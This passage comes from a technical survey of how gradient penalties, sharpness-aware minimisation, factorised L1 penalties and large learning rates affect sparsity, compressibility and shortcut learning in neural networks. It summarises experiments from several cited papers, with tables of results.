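| SGD, batches of 128 | 117,000 | 0.0017 | 95.70% |
| Full batch, same settings | 300 | 0.52 | 75.42% |
| Longer training, new learning-rate schedule | 3,000 | 0.035 | 87.36% |
| Gradient clipping added | 3,000 | 0.0017 | 93.85% |
| Penalty added, learning rate doubled, blocks of 128 | 3,000 | 0.0016 | 95.54% |
| Same, with blocks of 32 | 3,000 | 0.0016 | 95.68% |

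The plain full-batch run did badly mainly because it made too few updates. It made 300 passes over the data, as SGD did, but a full-batch run makes only one update per pass. Training for ten times as many passes, with a learning rate that rose slowly to 0.4 and then fell to about 0.1, added 12 percentage points.

Clipping added another 6.5 points. Whenever the full gradient was longer than 0.25, Geiping and colleagues scaled it down to that length, which limits how far one update can move the weights. The loss spiked repeatedly without clipping, but training with it reached the same training loss as SGD.

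The network recovered about 18 of the 20 missing points before the penalty was in use, mostly through better optimisation. Clipping may also have regularised the network somewhat, because the loss surface around the solution became flatter.

Geiping and colleagues divided the training images into fixed blocks, computed the gradient of each block, and added the average squared length of these gradients to the loss, multiplied by the theory's coefficient of η/4. The penalty closed the remaining accuracy gap of almost two points, removing 30% of the remaining errors. At the original learning rate, accuracy rose from 93.85% to 94.70% with blocks of 128 images and to 94.97% with blocks of 32.

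With the penalty, doubling the learning rate to 0.8 brought accuracy level with SGD's. The same change slightly lowered accuracy, to 93.75%, when there was no penalty. The penalty's coefficient is proportional to the learning rate, so doubling the rate also doubled the penalty's strength. The results therefore don't show whether the larger updates or the stronger penalty helped.

The penalty could not make up for poor optimisation. With blocks of 32, accuracy was 91.08% without clipping and 86.28% with only 300 updates.

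### Controls

If SGD already applies the penalty implicitly, adding it explicitly should change little. Geiping and colleagues found that adding it raised SGD's accuracy only from 95.70% to 95.81%, which is within the variation between runs. The penalty therefore seems to replace an effect SGD already has, rather than improve any network it is added to.

Injecting simple noise did not close the gap. Additive noise lowered the full-batch accuracy from 75.42% to 61.41%, while multiplicative noise raised it to 79.25%. However, this comparison used the plain run with 300 updates, which had barely fitted the training data, so it doesn't show whether noise could have replaced the penalty with longer training and clipping.

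Random crops and flips also add gradient noise, so the researchers left them out of the strictest test. Without them, the penalised full-batch run reached 89.17%. SGD reached 84.32% with its default settings and 90.07% with double the learning rate. To recover the benefit of varied images without randomness during training, the researchers also made ten fixed, altered copies of each image in advance. On this larger dataset, the penalised run reached 95.11% and SGD 95.20%.

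With the same recipe, two deeper ResNets and a DenseNet slightly exceeded their SGD baselines. VGG-16 needed a looser clipping limit and ended half a point below SGD, although its SGD results varied by more than that.

### Cost and limits

The penalised run makes 3,000 passes over the data instead of 300. Each pass also needs a second gradient computation, because the gradient of the penalty involves the Hessian. Geiping and colleagues approximated it by moving the weights a short distance ε along the gradient and measuring how the gradient changed:

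$$\nabla\,\tfrac12\lVert\nabla L\rVert^2\approx\frac{\nabla L(\theta+\varepsilon\nabla L(\theta))-\nabla L(\theta)}{\varepsilon}$$

The run needs about 20 times as much gradient computation in total as SGD. On eight GPUs, training took a little over three hours with this approximation and almost nine with exact differentiation. Karakida and colleagues counted the matrix multiplications in a network with many layers and found that the approximation needs twice as many as an ordinary gradient step, and exact differentiation three times as many.

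The approximation can also change the solution. Karakida and colleagues showed that moving uphill, as in the formula, strengthens the push towards sparsity in the diagonal network, while moving downhill can weaken or reverse it.

More recent methods aim to reduce the computation that gradient penalties require. *Layer-wise Adaptive Gradient Norm Penalizing Method for Efficient and Accurate Deep Learning* (2025) applies the penalty to only a few critical layers, which was enough to reduce the gradient norm of the whole network and improve validation accuracy. *CGD* (2025) builds a gradient penalty into a line search, which chooses the length of each update, and includes a variant that doesn't need the Hessian.

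The main limitation of the full-batch experiment for studying sparsity is that Geiping and colleagues measured only accuracy. Equal accuracy doesn't show whether the penalised network had more or fewer active neurons than the SGD network. The experiment also still used a large learning rate, which peaked at 0.8 in the final runs, compared with 0.1 for SGD.

### Other datasets

Novack, Kaur and colleagues (2022) ran the closest replication, covering four image datasets, in *Disentangling the Mechanisms Behind Implicit Regularization in SGD*. They compared ResNet-18 networks trained with batches of 128 and 5,120, then split each large batch into "micro-batches" of 128 and tried several penalties on them. The gradient penalty is the one described above. The Fisher penalty differs only in using labels drawn at random from the network's own predictions. The Jacobian penalty replaces the loss with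 a random combination of the network's outputs, so it doesn't depend on the size of the errors.

| Test accuracy (%) | Small batch | Large batch | Large + gradient penalty | Large + Fisher penalty | Large + Jacobian penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 92.33 | 90.00 | 91.98 | 91.79 | 90.46 |
| CIFAR-100 | 71.01 | 66.45 | 70.22 | 71.19 | 66.41 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 39.64 | 27.71 | 37.78 | 40.25 | 26.07 |
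| SVHN (house numbers) | 93.69 | 90.37 | 92.77 | 93.72 | 92.08 |

The gradient and Fisher penalties recovered most or all of the lost accuracy on every dataset. The Jacobian penalty did not, so shrinking the derivatives of the outputs is not enough, and weighting them by the loss seems to matter.

Micro-batch size mattered just as much. With micro-batches of 2,560 on CIFAR-100, the gradient penalty gave 64.23%, worse than no penalty. This agrees with Smith and colleagues' formula, in which larger batches leave less gradient noise to penalise.

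Novack and colleagues also found that success on CIFAR-10 does not reliably carry over to other datasets. Giving every update the same length nearly closed the gap with small batches for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, reaching 92.10% accuracy, but it reached only 66.83% on CIFAR-100, compared with 71.21% for small batches. The gradient penalty did work on CIFAR-100, but with batches of 5,120 rather than the full training set.

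The best coefficient was less predictable. The theory suggests a quarter of the small-batch learning rate, which is 0.025 for the ResNet-18 and about 0.04 for a VGG-11, but the best values in the experiments were 0.01 and 0.5, respectively. The penalty can replace the noise, but its strength still has to be tuned for each network.

### Sharpness-aware minimisation

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) is closely related to the gradient penalty, and there is direct evidence of how it affects a network's features. SAM is designed to minimise the highest loss within a distance ρ of the current weights. In practice, it moves the weights a distance ρ uphill, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original weights. To first order, this adds a penalty of ρ‖∇L‖ to the loss. The gradient norm is not squared, so when the gradient shrinks tenfold, the penalty shrinks tenfold instead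 of a hundredfold. Karakida and colleagues showed that the finite-difference version of the gradient penalty gives exactly the SAM update when its coefficient γ equals the distance parameter ε.

Like the gradient penalty, SAM works best on small batches. When Geiping and colleagues applied it to the full gradient in their longer run, average accuracy fell from 87.36% to 68.77%, with large differences between runs.

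SAM reduces the number of dimensions that features occupy. In *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Leads to Low-Rank Features*, Andriushchenko, Bahri and colleagues (2023) measured feature rank as the number of principal components needed to explain 99% of the variance in a layer's activations. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. As ρ increased, the rank in an intermediate block fell steadily, while test error first improved and then got worse. The same happened with a small learning rate and no momentum or weight decay, so SAM can lower the rank without a large learning rate. However, the trend was clear only with data augmentation.

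The effect also appears in published ImageNet models, though less consistently. Halfway through the vision transformer ViT-B/16, the feature rank was 412 after standard training and 346 after SAM. In one MLP-Mixer model, the rank three quarters of the way through the network was higher with SAM, at 477 compared with 301 after standard training.

In a ReLU network with one hidden layer, part of the reduction in rank comes from activations that SAM sets to zero. For the squared loss on one example, the gradient norm is the size of the error times the norm of the prediction's gradient. The prediction's gradient includes the activations, so penalizing the norm tends to lower them, some to zero. The squared gradient penalty contains the same derivatives and might also make activations sparser, but Geiping and colleagues did not check this. In deeper networks with skip connections or self-attention,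 SAM lowers the rank in a more complicated way.

Lower rank is probably not why SAM improves accuracy. When Andriushchenko, Bahri and colleagues imposed low-rank features directly, the networks did not generalise better on natural data. An engineer can use ρ to control feature rank, but the value that gives the lowest rank will usually be too high for the best accuracy.

SAM can also make a model rely on the wrong features. In *Minor First, Major Last*, Moon, Si and Yun (2026) studied a diagonal linear network that classifies a single example with input (1, 2). GD eventually relies on the second, stronger feature. One variant of SAM moves every weight by the same amount ρ before computing the gradient. If both weights of a coefficient start at the same value below ρ, this move makes them negative, and the resulting gradient pushes the original weights towards zero. With ρ = 0.1 and starting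 weights of 0.2 for the first feature and 0.05 for the second, the variant keeps the weaker feature and removes the stronger one. If all the weights start below 0.1, it removes both.

The standard form of SAM limits the total distance the weights move instead of moving every weight equally. Moon and colleagues proved that if it drives the loss to zero and its weights converge in direction, it reaches the same sparse solution as GD. During training, however, it can rely on the weaker feature first and switch to the stronger one later, so the feature the model uses can depend on when training stops.

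## Explicit penalties that target weights and neurons

Gradient penalties and SAM can reduce the number of active neurons or the rank of the features, but only as a side effect. An L1 penalty acts directly on the weights, so the user chooses what becomes sparse. Engineers rarely train neural networks this way because ordinary gradient steps work poorly with the L1 penalty. Writing each weight as a product of two parameters solves most of this problem. It also makes every weight a coefficient of a diagonal linear network, so the learning rate again affects sparsity.

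### Why gradient steps miss zero

An L1 penalty λ|w| pushes every weight toward zero equally hard, so a gradient step moves an unneeded weight by ηλ, even when the weight is closer to zero than that. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.01, a weight of 0.0004 moves to −0.0006, then back to 0.0004, and keeps alternating for the rest of training. Gradient noise widens the swings, since a batch gradient of 0.1 moves the weight by 0.01, ten times as far as the penalty does. Soft thresholding would set the weight to exactly zero, but standard optimisers don't include it.

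*spred* (Ziyin and Wang, 2022) tested this on Lasso problems with uncorrelated inputs, for which a formula gives the exact solution. Neither GD nor Adam reached a sparse solution when applied directly to the L1 penalty, at any learning rate tried from 0.001 to 1.

Removing the small weights after training doesn't fully solve the problem. *Deep Weight Factorization* trained a small network on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images, using SGD and an L1 penalty. After pruning, the network still needed twice as many weights to reach 80% test accuracy as one trained with the product method below. Both comparisons applied the penalty with plain gradient steps, so they are evidence only against that way of applying it.

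### Two factors and weight decay

Write each weight as w = uv, train u and v, and apply weight decay to both. As in the diagonal linear network, this amounts to an L1 penalty on w, because

$$\frac{\lambda}{2}(u^2+v^2)=\lambda\,|uv|+\frac{\lambda}{2}\big(|u|-|v|\big)^2$$

The last term is zero when the two factors have the same size and positive otherwise. For w = 4, the penalty is 4λ with factors (2, 2) and about 32λ with factors (8, 0.5). The rest of the loss depends only on the product, so training can always lower the total loss by bringing unequal factors closer in size while keeping their product fixed.

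The factors are also equal in size wherever the gradient of the penalized loss vanishes. If g is the derivative of the unpenalized loss with respect to w, the gradient vanishes when gv + λu = 0 and gu + λv = 0. Multiplying the first equation by u and the second by v gives u² = v². Ziyin and Wang proved that, for a general loss, every local minimum of the product version corresponds to a local minimum of the L1 problem and vice versa. The method can therefore end in a bad local minimum only if the L1 problem already has one.

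In the Lasso test, the product version matched the exact solution at every penalty strength. This version doubles the number of trained weights, but a training step for ResNet-18 took less than 5% longer. With batches above 50 examples, the extra memory was too small to notice.

The coefficient λ also has a more direct interpretation than the learning rate η or the batch size. At a minimum of the penalized loss, the gradient of the training loss with respect to each nonzero weight has size λ, so setting a small weight of size c to zero raises the training loss by roughly λc.

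### The learning rate sets the time to zero

Suppose u and v are equal and the data loss contributes no gradient. Each step then multiplies both factors by 1 − ηλ, and therefore w by (1 − ηλ)². The steps shrink along with the weight, so it doesn't jump back and forth across zero. It never becomes exactly zero either, but it can get so small that the cut-off for counting it as zero hardly matters. Ziyin and Wang suggest 0.001 for neural networks, and *Deep Weight Factorization* uses about 10⁻⁷.

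The learning rate affects how long training takes to approach the penalised minimum, but not where that minimum is. With λ = 0.001, a weight of 0.05 falls below 10⁻⁷ after about 13,000 steps at η = 0.5 and about 6.5 million steps at η = 0.001. A run with a low learning rate can therefore fit the data and finish long before its unneeded weights have disappeared.

This may explain why the factorised network became sparse only at a large learning rate. *Deep Weight Factorization* suggests instead that large learning rates strengthen stochastic collapse, the pull of gradient noise towards simpler networks. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations, but a search over eight learning rates and 20 penalty coefficients somewhat favours the first, simpler one, because the best learning rate tended to be higher when the penalty was weaker. None of the smallest learning rates gave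 the best result at any level of sparsity. A small η would need a very large λ to remove weights in time, which would also damage the fit.

The best learning rates were slightly below the point where training became unstable. In a ResNet-18 with four factors per weight, keeping the rate high throughout training made the network sparse, but it generalised poorly. When the rate started high and then dropped suddenly, most of the sparsity appeared before the drop and most of the accuracy after it.

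### Accuracy at high sparsity

Ziyin and Wang applied the method to every weight of a ResNet-18. On CIFAR-10, the network kept more than 90% accuracy with one weight in 500 left, compared with 93% for the dense network. It was about five times as sparse as the networks that any other pruning method they tested produced at the same accuracy.

The product method was also tested on medical datasets with about 300 patients and 40,000 gene measurements each. The aim was to predict a diagnosis or survival time from a few genes. One extra number multiplied all the weights attached to each gene, so the penalty removed whole genes. The best version of the method beat a standard feature-selection method on five of the six datasets. A neural network with an ordinary L1 penalty did worse than the product method on all six.

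*Deep Weight Factorization* extends the product to D factors. Weight decay with coefficient λ/D on each squared factor amounts to the penalty λ|w|^(2/D), as in deeper diagonal networks. With four factors, the penalty on a weight of 0.0001 is 0.01λ, a hundred times its L1 penalty, while the penalty on a weight of 1 is λ in both cases. The table gives the highest compression ratio (total weights divided by non-zero weights) at which test accuracy stayed within five percentage points of the dense network's.

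| Network and dataset | 2 factors | 3 factors | 4 factors | Best pruning baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-300-100, Fashion-MNIST | 141 | 506 | 486 | 156 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 466 | 573 | 445 | 211 |
| VGG-19, CIFAR-100 | 484 | 440 | 215 | 46 |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 60 | 67 | 13 | 60 |

Factorisation's advantage is largest at extreme sparsity. On handwritten digits, with 90% of the weights of LeNet-300-100 removed, deleting the smallest weights gave 98.3% accuracy, about a point better than factorisation. With 99.5% removed, factorisation with three or four factors kept about 96% accuracy, compared with 93% for deletion.

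A larger λ gave a sparser network at every depth tested, but the amount of sparsity can't be predicted from λ alone, because it also depends on the network and the number of factors. Users therefore have to train a series of networks with different values of λ to find the one they want.

Products of several factors are also sensitive to their initial values. If each of four factors starts at a typical size of 0.05, their product is about 0.000006, and the signal shrinks toward zero as it passes through the layers. *Deep Weight Factorization* avoids this by enlarging the initial factors and rejecting values too close to zero. Using more than four factors made training less stable without improving the results.

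### The same penalty on a ReLU neuron

A ReLU neuron already contains a product. Its contribution to the output is a·max(0, w·x), where w holds the incoming weights and the bias, and a is the outgoing weight. Doubling w and halving a changes nothing, so the earlier argument applies:

$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\big(a^2+\lVert w\rVert^2\big)\;\ge\;\lambda\,|a|\,\lVert w\rVert$$

Once the two layers are balanced, ordinary weight decay penalises each neuron in proportion to the size of its contribution, as an L1 penalty on neurons would. The argument depends on a neuron's output growing with its incoming weights, so it may not hold in networks with normalisation layers.

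For example, suppose two neurons with a = 1 have incoming weights (3, 0) and (0, 4), and both are active on exactly the same training examples. After balancing, their total penalty is 3λ + 4λ = 7λ. A single neuron with weights (3, 4) gives the same outputs on the training set with a penalty of only 5λ. If the two neurons had pointed in the same direction, merging them would not have reduced the penalty. Weight decay therefore reduces the number of different directions, but not the number of neurons that share a direction.

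This is another reason why merged neurons in a network trained with weight decay don't prove that gradient noise merged them.

### Collapse onto a few directions

Liang, Jacobs and Montúfar (2026), in *Implicit Bias of SGD in Multivariate ReLU Networks*, proved that SGD can reach such a solution. They trained a network with one hidden layer using the squared loss and weight decay, and added Gaussian noise to all the weights at every step. Their result describes the end of training as the width goes to infinity, the learning rate goes to zero and, finally, the added noise goes to zero.

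In that limit, the incoming weights and biases lie along at most 2P − 1 directions, where P is the number of ways a flat boundary can divide the training inputs into two groups, including the case where all inputs are on one side. For three points on a line, P is 3, so the network uses at most five directions, however many neurons it has.

The bound holds because weight decay shrinks a neuron to zero unless the data pulls against it strongly enough. For neurons active on the same examples, this pull is strongest in one direction, and when the noise vanishes, only neurons along that direction avoid decaying to zero. Each activation pattern therefore has at most one surviving direction, and the pattern in which a neuron is never active has none.

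Several facts suggest that the penalty explains most of this sparsity:

- A 2020 result by de Dios and Bruna gives almost the same bound without any training dynamics. The smallest-norm network that fits the data exactly needs at most 2P neurons, only one more than the new bound.
- The proof requires positive weight decay. The added noise mainly ensures that training has a unique end state that doesn't depend on the initial weights.
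- More Gaussian noise makes the collapse less complete. At any fixed noise level, the weights remain spread out and the learned function is smoother.
- Batch noise averages out because the learning rate goes to zero, so the theorem doesn't describe the large learning rates discussed in earlier sections.

The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of noise either. Liang and colleagues trained 1,000 neurons on nine points in two dimensions, with λ = 0.01 and no Gaussian noise. The bound allows at most 73 directions in this case. After two million steps, the remaining neurons had gathered into a few tight clusters, each less than 0.05 degrees wide. But the initial weights had a standard deviation of only 0.001, and earlier work had shown that very small initial weights can also make neurons align.

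The bound on the number of directions is the same for every positive penalty coefficient λ, although a stronger penalty limits how steep the learned function can be. The actual number of directions may change with λ, but the theorem doesn't show how. The bound also grows quickly with the number of inputs. For 1,000 inputs in general position in ten dimensions, it is about 5 × 10²³, far more than the number of neurons in any real network.

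### Applying the penalty and then removing it

Weight decay on factors can have a lasting effect even if the user later turns it off. One step changes the difference between the squared factors by

$$u^2-v^2\;\leftarrow\;\big[(1-\eta\lambda)^2-(\eta g)^2\big]\,(u^2-v^2)$$

Without weight decay, this reduces to the earlier formula for the diagonal network, where the difference sets the effective initialisation. Gradient noise shrinks this difference through the term (ηg)², while weight decay adds about 2ηλ to the shrinkage per step, an amount that is the same for every weight and known in advance. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, noise contributes more than weight decay if the typical gradient for a weight is above 0.1.

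Weight decay thus avoids the main problem of full-batch GD at large learning rates, which is that the useful coefficients accumulate the most gain. It is also easy to plan, because the number of steps it needs does not depend on the dataset. At η = 0.1 and λ = 0.001, reducing the effective initialisation α from 1 to 0.01 takes about 46,000 steps.

*Mask in the Mirror* (Jacobs and Burkholz, 2024) used this to design a penalty schedule. It proved that, in underdetermined linear regression, gradient flow still reaches an interpolator if the penalty fades to zero and its total over training is finite. The interpolator minimises the hyperbolic entropy with the reduced α, so it can be close to the sparsest L1 solution. A constant L1 penalty keeps shrinking the useful coefficients below the values that fit the data. The drawback of the schedule, as with a small initialisation, is that guaranteed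 convergence slows as the effective α shrinks.

The timing matters because strong decay can also fix the signs of the weights. Once u and v have exactly the same size, each step multiplies both by the same number. Their product, the weight, is then multiplied by a square, so it can't change sign. Jacobs and Burkholz suggest that noise and a large learning rate might help in practice, but neither can change the sign when the two factors are exactly balanced. Their method, PILoT, instead starts with u² − v² = 1 and raises the penalty gradually, which gives weights time to change sign.

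During the first half of training, PILoT raises the coefficient as long as training accuracy improves and the sum of absolute weights is above a chosen threshold. Otherwise, it lowers the coefficient, as it always does in the second half. The threshold is closer to a sparsity target than λ is, but it limits the total size of the weights, not the number of non-zero weights.

In a diagonal network with 40 examples, 100 features and 5 useful coefficients, PILoT's starting point with a fading penalty recovered the true solution. The balanced version of spred failed to recover it with every schedule tested. In a separate experiment on ImageNet, a dense ResNet-50 reached 77.0% accuracy. The comparison also includes STR, which learns a soft threshold for the weights.

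| Approximate share of zero weights | STR | spred | PILoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 76.2% | 72.6% | 75.6% |
| 90% | 74.0% | 71.8% | 74.0% |
| 95% | 70.4% | 69.5% | 71.3% |
| 98% | 61.5% | 62.7% | 64.1% |

PILoT has a clear lead only at the highest sparsity. Its advantage over spred at 80% sparsity depends on the starting point, since spred reached 75.5% when it began from a trained network.

*Mirror, Mirror of the Flow* (Jacobs, Zhou and Burkholz, 2025) generalised the theory to other ways of building weights from factors. It describes three lasting effects of an explicit penalty. The penalty can change the type of implicit bias, for example from L2 to L1, shift the point that training favours away from the initial weights and towards zero, and limit the range of values that the bias can take. In the paper's experiments, turning off weight decay partway through training could improve generalisation,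 including when fine-tuning language models.

They call the sparsity from noise and large learning rates "uncontrollable" and present the penalty as the controllable alternative. The contrast is fair for the models their theorem covers, because the change in bias depends on the initial weights, the factorisation and the total penalty applied, but not on the loss. But the theorem assumes gradient flow and requires the factors to meet strict conditions. Multiplying all the weights of a neuron by one shared factor violates these conditions, so the theory doesn't cover this simple way to remove whole neurons.

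### Changing the update rule

Jacobs, Gadhikar and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperbolic Aware Minimization*, get a similar effect without doubling the number of weights. After an ordinary optimiser step, their method multiplies each weight θ by

$$\exp\!\big(-\eta\,(\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\theta)\,g+\beta)\big)$$

where g is the gradient, α sets how strongly the update depends on the size of the weight, and β sets the shrinkage. (This α is a setting of the method and not the initialisation size.) With plain gradient steps and a small learning rate, the weights settle where

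$$g=-\frac{\beta\,\theta}{1+\alpha|\theta|}$$

For weights much larger than 1/α, the right side has a nearly constant size of β/α, like an L1 penalty. For much smaller weights, it is proportional to θ, like weight decay. The method should therefore produce many small weights but few exact zeros, and the paper describes its bias as mild. The paper reports that the update improves accuracy both in dense networks and when combined with separate pruning methods. Weights can change sign because the ordinary gradient step still works at zero. The learning rate η cancels out of the formula above, so α and β can set the balance independently of η, though η still determines how fast training reaches it.

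Separate learning rates for each weight can change the penalty itself. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Analysis of Sparse Optimization*, write each weight as x = y^K, apply weight decay to y, and rescale the gradient according to the size of y. In the simplest version, a step is

$$y\leftarrow(1-\eta\lambda)\,y-\eta\,y^M\,\nabla f(x)$$

where f is the loss and M is a setting below K − 1. If y is positive and stops changing, ∇f = −λy^(1−M), which is what a penalty proportional to |x|^(1+(1−M)/K) would give. With K = 5 and M = 2, the exponent is 0.8. Ordinary gradient steps correspond to M = 4 and an exponent of 0.4. The rescaling changes the penalty because it applies to the gradient but not to the weight decay.

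K and M therefore set the shape of the penalty, and λ sets its strength. Choosing M involves a trade-off. In an example with K odd, training starts at y = −1 and the target is y = 1. Ordinary steps with a small learning rate never get past zero, while steps with M = 0 reach the target. But M = 0 gives an exponent above 1, which doesn't favour sparsity unless the user adds a term ε to the rescaling.

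Xu and colleagues report that their method produces sparser ResNets than an L1 penalty does on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, at similar accuracy. They prove that each weight ends close to zero or close to a point where the penalised loss has zero slope. Zero always satisfies this condition, so training could still remove a useful weight and get stuck.

### Making neurons die

*Maxwell's Demon at Work* (2024) uses gradient noise and a penalty together to remove whole neurons. A ReLU neuron is dead if it outputs zero on every training example. It then receives no gradient from the loss, so it usually stays dead. The method, Demon Pruning, adds regularisation and injects noise only into active neurons. Noise can then push an active neuron into the dead state but can't push it back out.

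The program finds dead neurons by checking their outputs on a few batches and deletes them during training, which speeds up the rest of training. This gives a smaller ordinary network, whereas the methods above mostly leave scattered zero weights.

The penalty and the noise level control how quickly neurons die, but not how many remain. The learning rate should also strongly affect that speed. If random steps of equal size move a neuron towards the dead state, halving the step size roughly quadruples the time needed to reach it. A few batches may also not be enough to distinguish a dead neuron from one that responds only to rare inputs, so deleting a neuron that appears dead could remove something the network needs.

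## Large learning rates and other regularisers compared on compression and robustness

Few experiments compare a large learning rate with explicit penalties on the same networks. Barsbey and colleagues did this in their 2025 study, which also showed that large learning rates make activations sparser. They judged each method on compressibility, meaning how much of its accuracy a network keeps after pruning, and on robustness to spurious correlations, which are features that predict the label in the training data but not in general.

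Colored MNIST, a set of coloured handwritten digits, is a simple example. In 97.5% of the training images, the colour matches the digit, so a network can classify nearly all of them by colour alone. This shortcut misclassifies the other 2.5%, which are called conflicting examples. In the test set, colour and digit are unrelated, so a network that uses only colour gets about 10% right.

### Datasets, networks and learning rates

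Barsbey and colleagues used eight datasets with a known shortcut and three ordinary ones. In Double MNIST, the label is the left digit, and a brighter digit on the right is the shortcut. MNIST-CIFAR pairs each CIFAR-10 photograph with a digit that usually predicts its class. In CelebA's photographs of celebrities, hair colour and gender are correlated.

The networks ranged from small fully connected ones to large ResNets and a Swin Transformer. Most runs used SGD with no explicit penalty and stopped once the network fitted every training example. The researchers raised the learning rate until training diverged or test accuracy dropped by more than 25% for any random seed.

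To measure compressibility, they removed between 10% and 90% of the parameters, whole neurons or filters at a time, and recorded the fraction of test accuracy that remained. Their prunability score combines nine such measurements, and a score of 1 means no loss of accuracy. The table gives the lowest and highest values across the learning rates tested. Both accuracy and prunability generally rose with the learning rate.

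| Network and dataset | Learning rates | Test accuracy (%) | Prunability |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, Colored MNIST | 0.001–0.25 | 68.3–91.5 | 0.25–0.77 |
| ResNet-50, Double MNIST | 0.001–0.1 | 42.0–95.7 | 0.23–0.50 |
| ResNet-18, MNIST-CIFAR | 0.001–0.25 | 26.2–47.5 | 0.31–0.74 |
| Swin Transformer, CelebA (worst group) | 10⁻⁷–10⁻⁴ | 40.9–48.2 | 0.34–0.61 |
| Fully connected, MNIST-CIFAR | 0.001–0.01 | 35.2–35.4 | 0.93–0.94 |

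The CelebA figure is the accuracy on the group of images the network classifies worst. Even the best learning rate left it below the 50% expected from guessing between two classes. The learning rate had little effect on the fully connected network, but 25% of that network's training examples were conflicting, compared with 10% for the ResNet, so the shortcut predicted the labels less reliably. Its results also show that prunability is a relative score, since a network with 35% accuracy can score 0.94.

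Larger networks gained more from a well-chosen learning rate. On Colored MNIST, changing the learning rate shifted test accuracy by about 3 percentage points in a fully connected network, 23 in ResNet-18 and 31 in ResNet-50.

### Learning rate against other settings

Barsbey and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on three datasets and varied one setting at a time. Besides the L1 penalty and weight decay (the L2 penalty), they tested focal loss, which gives less weight to examples the network already classifies confidently, and ASAM, a version of SAM that accounts for the rescaling of weights. Each cell in the table below gives a method's highest test accuracy and highest prunability, which may come from different runs.

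| Method | Range on Colored MNIST | Colored MNIST | MNIST-CIFAR | Double MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.001–0.15 | 92.2% / 0.80 | 47.5% / 0.69 | 96.4% / 0.80 |
| Batch size | 100 down to 3 | 90.3% / 0.66 | 46.2% / 0.53 | 96.6% / 0.51 |
| Momentum | 0.1–0.99 | 91.2% / 0.75 | 46.4% / 0.67 | 95.7% / 0.76 |
| L1 penalty | 10⁻⁵–0.001 | 90.3% / 0.86 | 46.1% / 0.85 | 95.9% / 0.93 |
| L2 penalty | 0.0001–0.05 | 89.7% / 0.76 | 47.1% / 0.62 | 97.1% / 0.73 |
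| Focal loss | 0.001–25 | 91.8% / 0.65 | 40.4% / 0.60 | 95.9% / 0.66 |
| ASAM | 0.01–10 | 91.0% / 0.52 | 34.1% / 0.77 | 95.8% / 0.63 |
| High learning rate plus L2 | 10⁻⁵–0.001 | 94.3% / 0.87 | 48.3% / 0.73 | 97.8% / 0.89 |

The case for a large learning rate is that it did fairly well on every property at once, though other methods did better on some. The L1 penalty made networks easier to prune than a large learning rate did on all three datasets, by a wide margin on MNIST-CIFAR. Among single methods, a large learning rate gave the best accuracy on two datasets, but the L2 penalty and small batches both did slightly better on Double MNIST. Barsbey and colleagues also measured how strongly individual neurons respond to the true class, and both penalties did better than a large learning rate on this measure on every dataset. Combining a large learning rate with an L2 penalty gave the highest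 accuracy on all three datasets.

The methods were probably not tuned equally. On Colored MNIST, the weakest settings of batch size, momentum, focal loss and ASAM all gave between 68.2% and 68.7%, and a learning rate of 0.001 gave 68.3% in the main experiments. This suggests that the other methods ran at a learning rate of about 0.001, where penalties act slowly. With an L2 coefficient of 0.05, the strongest in the table, a weight with no other gradient would need about 46,000 steps, or 77 passes through the data, to shrink tenfold. A network could fit the training set long before that, so the penalties might have done better with a learning rate tuned for each.

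Changing momentum or batch size is partly equivalent to changing the learning rate. Momentum of 0.99 multiplies the effective learning rate by 100, and cutting the batch size from 100 to 3 multiplies the ratio of learning rate to batch size (η/B) by 33. The learning rate itself varied by a factor of 100 to 250. On all three datasets, the learning rate gave the highest prunability of these three settings and batch size the lowest, as one would expect if the effect depended mainly on how much each setting could be varied. The comparison therefore can't show that small batches are inherently worse than large learning rates.

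An engineer who only wants to prune would do better with the L1 penalty, even though it was not the best match for the test, because it acts on single weights and the pruning removed whole neurons. The results table has no run that combines the L1 penalty with a high learning rate, which would be the obvious combination to try.

### Confident mistakes

Barsbey and colleagues attribute the robustness to how cross-entropy loss treats confident mistakes. Networks tend to learn the simple shortcut first, whatever the learning rate. At that stage, they classify most examples correctly but misclassify those that conflict with the shortcut. A large learning rate then makes the weights grow quickly, which scales up the scores the network gives each class.

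Suppose there are two classes and the network's preferred class always leads by a score of k. The loss on an example is

$$\ln(1+e^{-k})\ \text{if the prediction is right},\qquad \ln(1+e^{k})\ \text{if it is wrong}$$

For k = 1, the loss is 0.31 on an example that fits the shortcut and 1.31 on one that conflicts with it. For k = 5, the losses are 0.007 and 5.01. If 2.5% of the examples are conflicting, their share of the total loss rises from about 10% at k = 1 to 95% at k = 5. The gradient then works mainly against the shortcut, as if the training set contained many more conflicting examples. With a small learning rate, this effect is weaker, so the network can keep the shortcut and memorise the conflicting examples.

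The evidence for this is mostly correlational. In ResNet-18 runs on several datasets, final test accuracy was higher when conflicting examples reached a higher peak share of the batch loss. Barsbey and colleagues also tracked individual neurons on Colored MNIST. At η = 0.1, nearly all the neurons that responded more to the digit than to its colour after about ten steps still did so at the end of training, while those that responded more to colour were much less stable.

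A more direct test would reweight the examples without changing the learning rate, and focal loss comes close to this. It raised accuracy on Colored MNIST from 68% to 92%, about as much as a large learning rate did. On MNIST-CIFAR it reached only 40%, compared with 47.5% with a large learning rate. Reweighting could therefore account for most of the benefit on Colored MNIST but only part of it on MNIST-CIFAR.

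This explanation requires fast-growing scores but not gradient noise. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, give noise a larger role. In their theory, full-batch GD mainly trains the part of a network that uses the shortcut, while minibatch SGD mainly trains the part that uses the true feature. They assume that the two parts already exist and do not overlap. Their theory uses the squared loss, so it does not involve the cross-entropy mechanism. On a two-class version of Colored MNIST, smaller batches did reduce reliance on the shortcut, so both explanations may be partly right.

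SGD does not always protect against shortcuts. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) analyses a task where the true feature is quadratic and the shortcut is simpler. The shortcut competes with the true feature and eventually suppresses it.

### Ordinary image datasets

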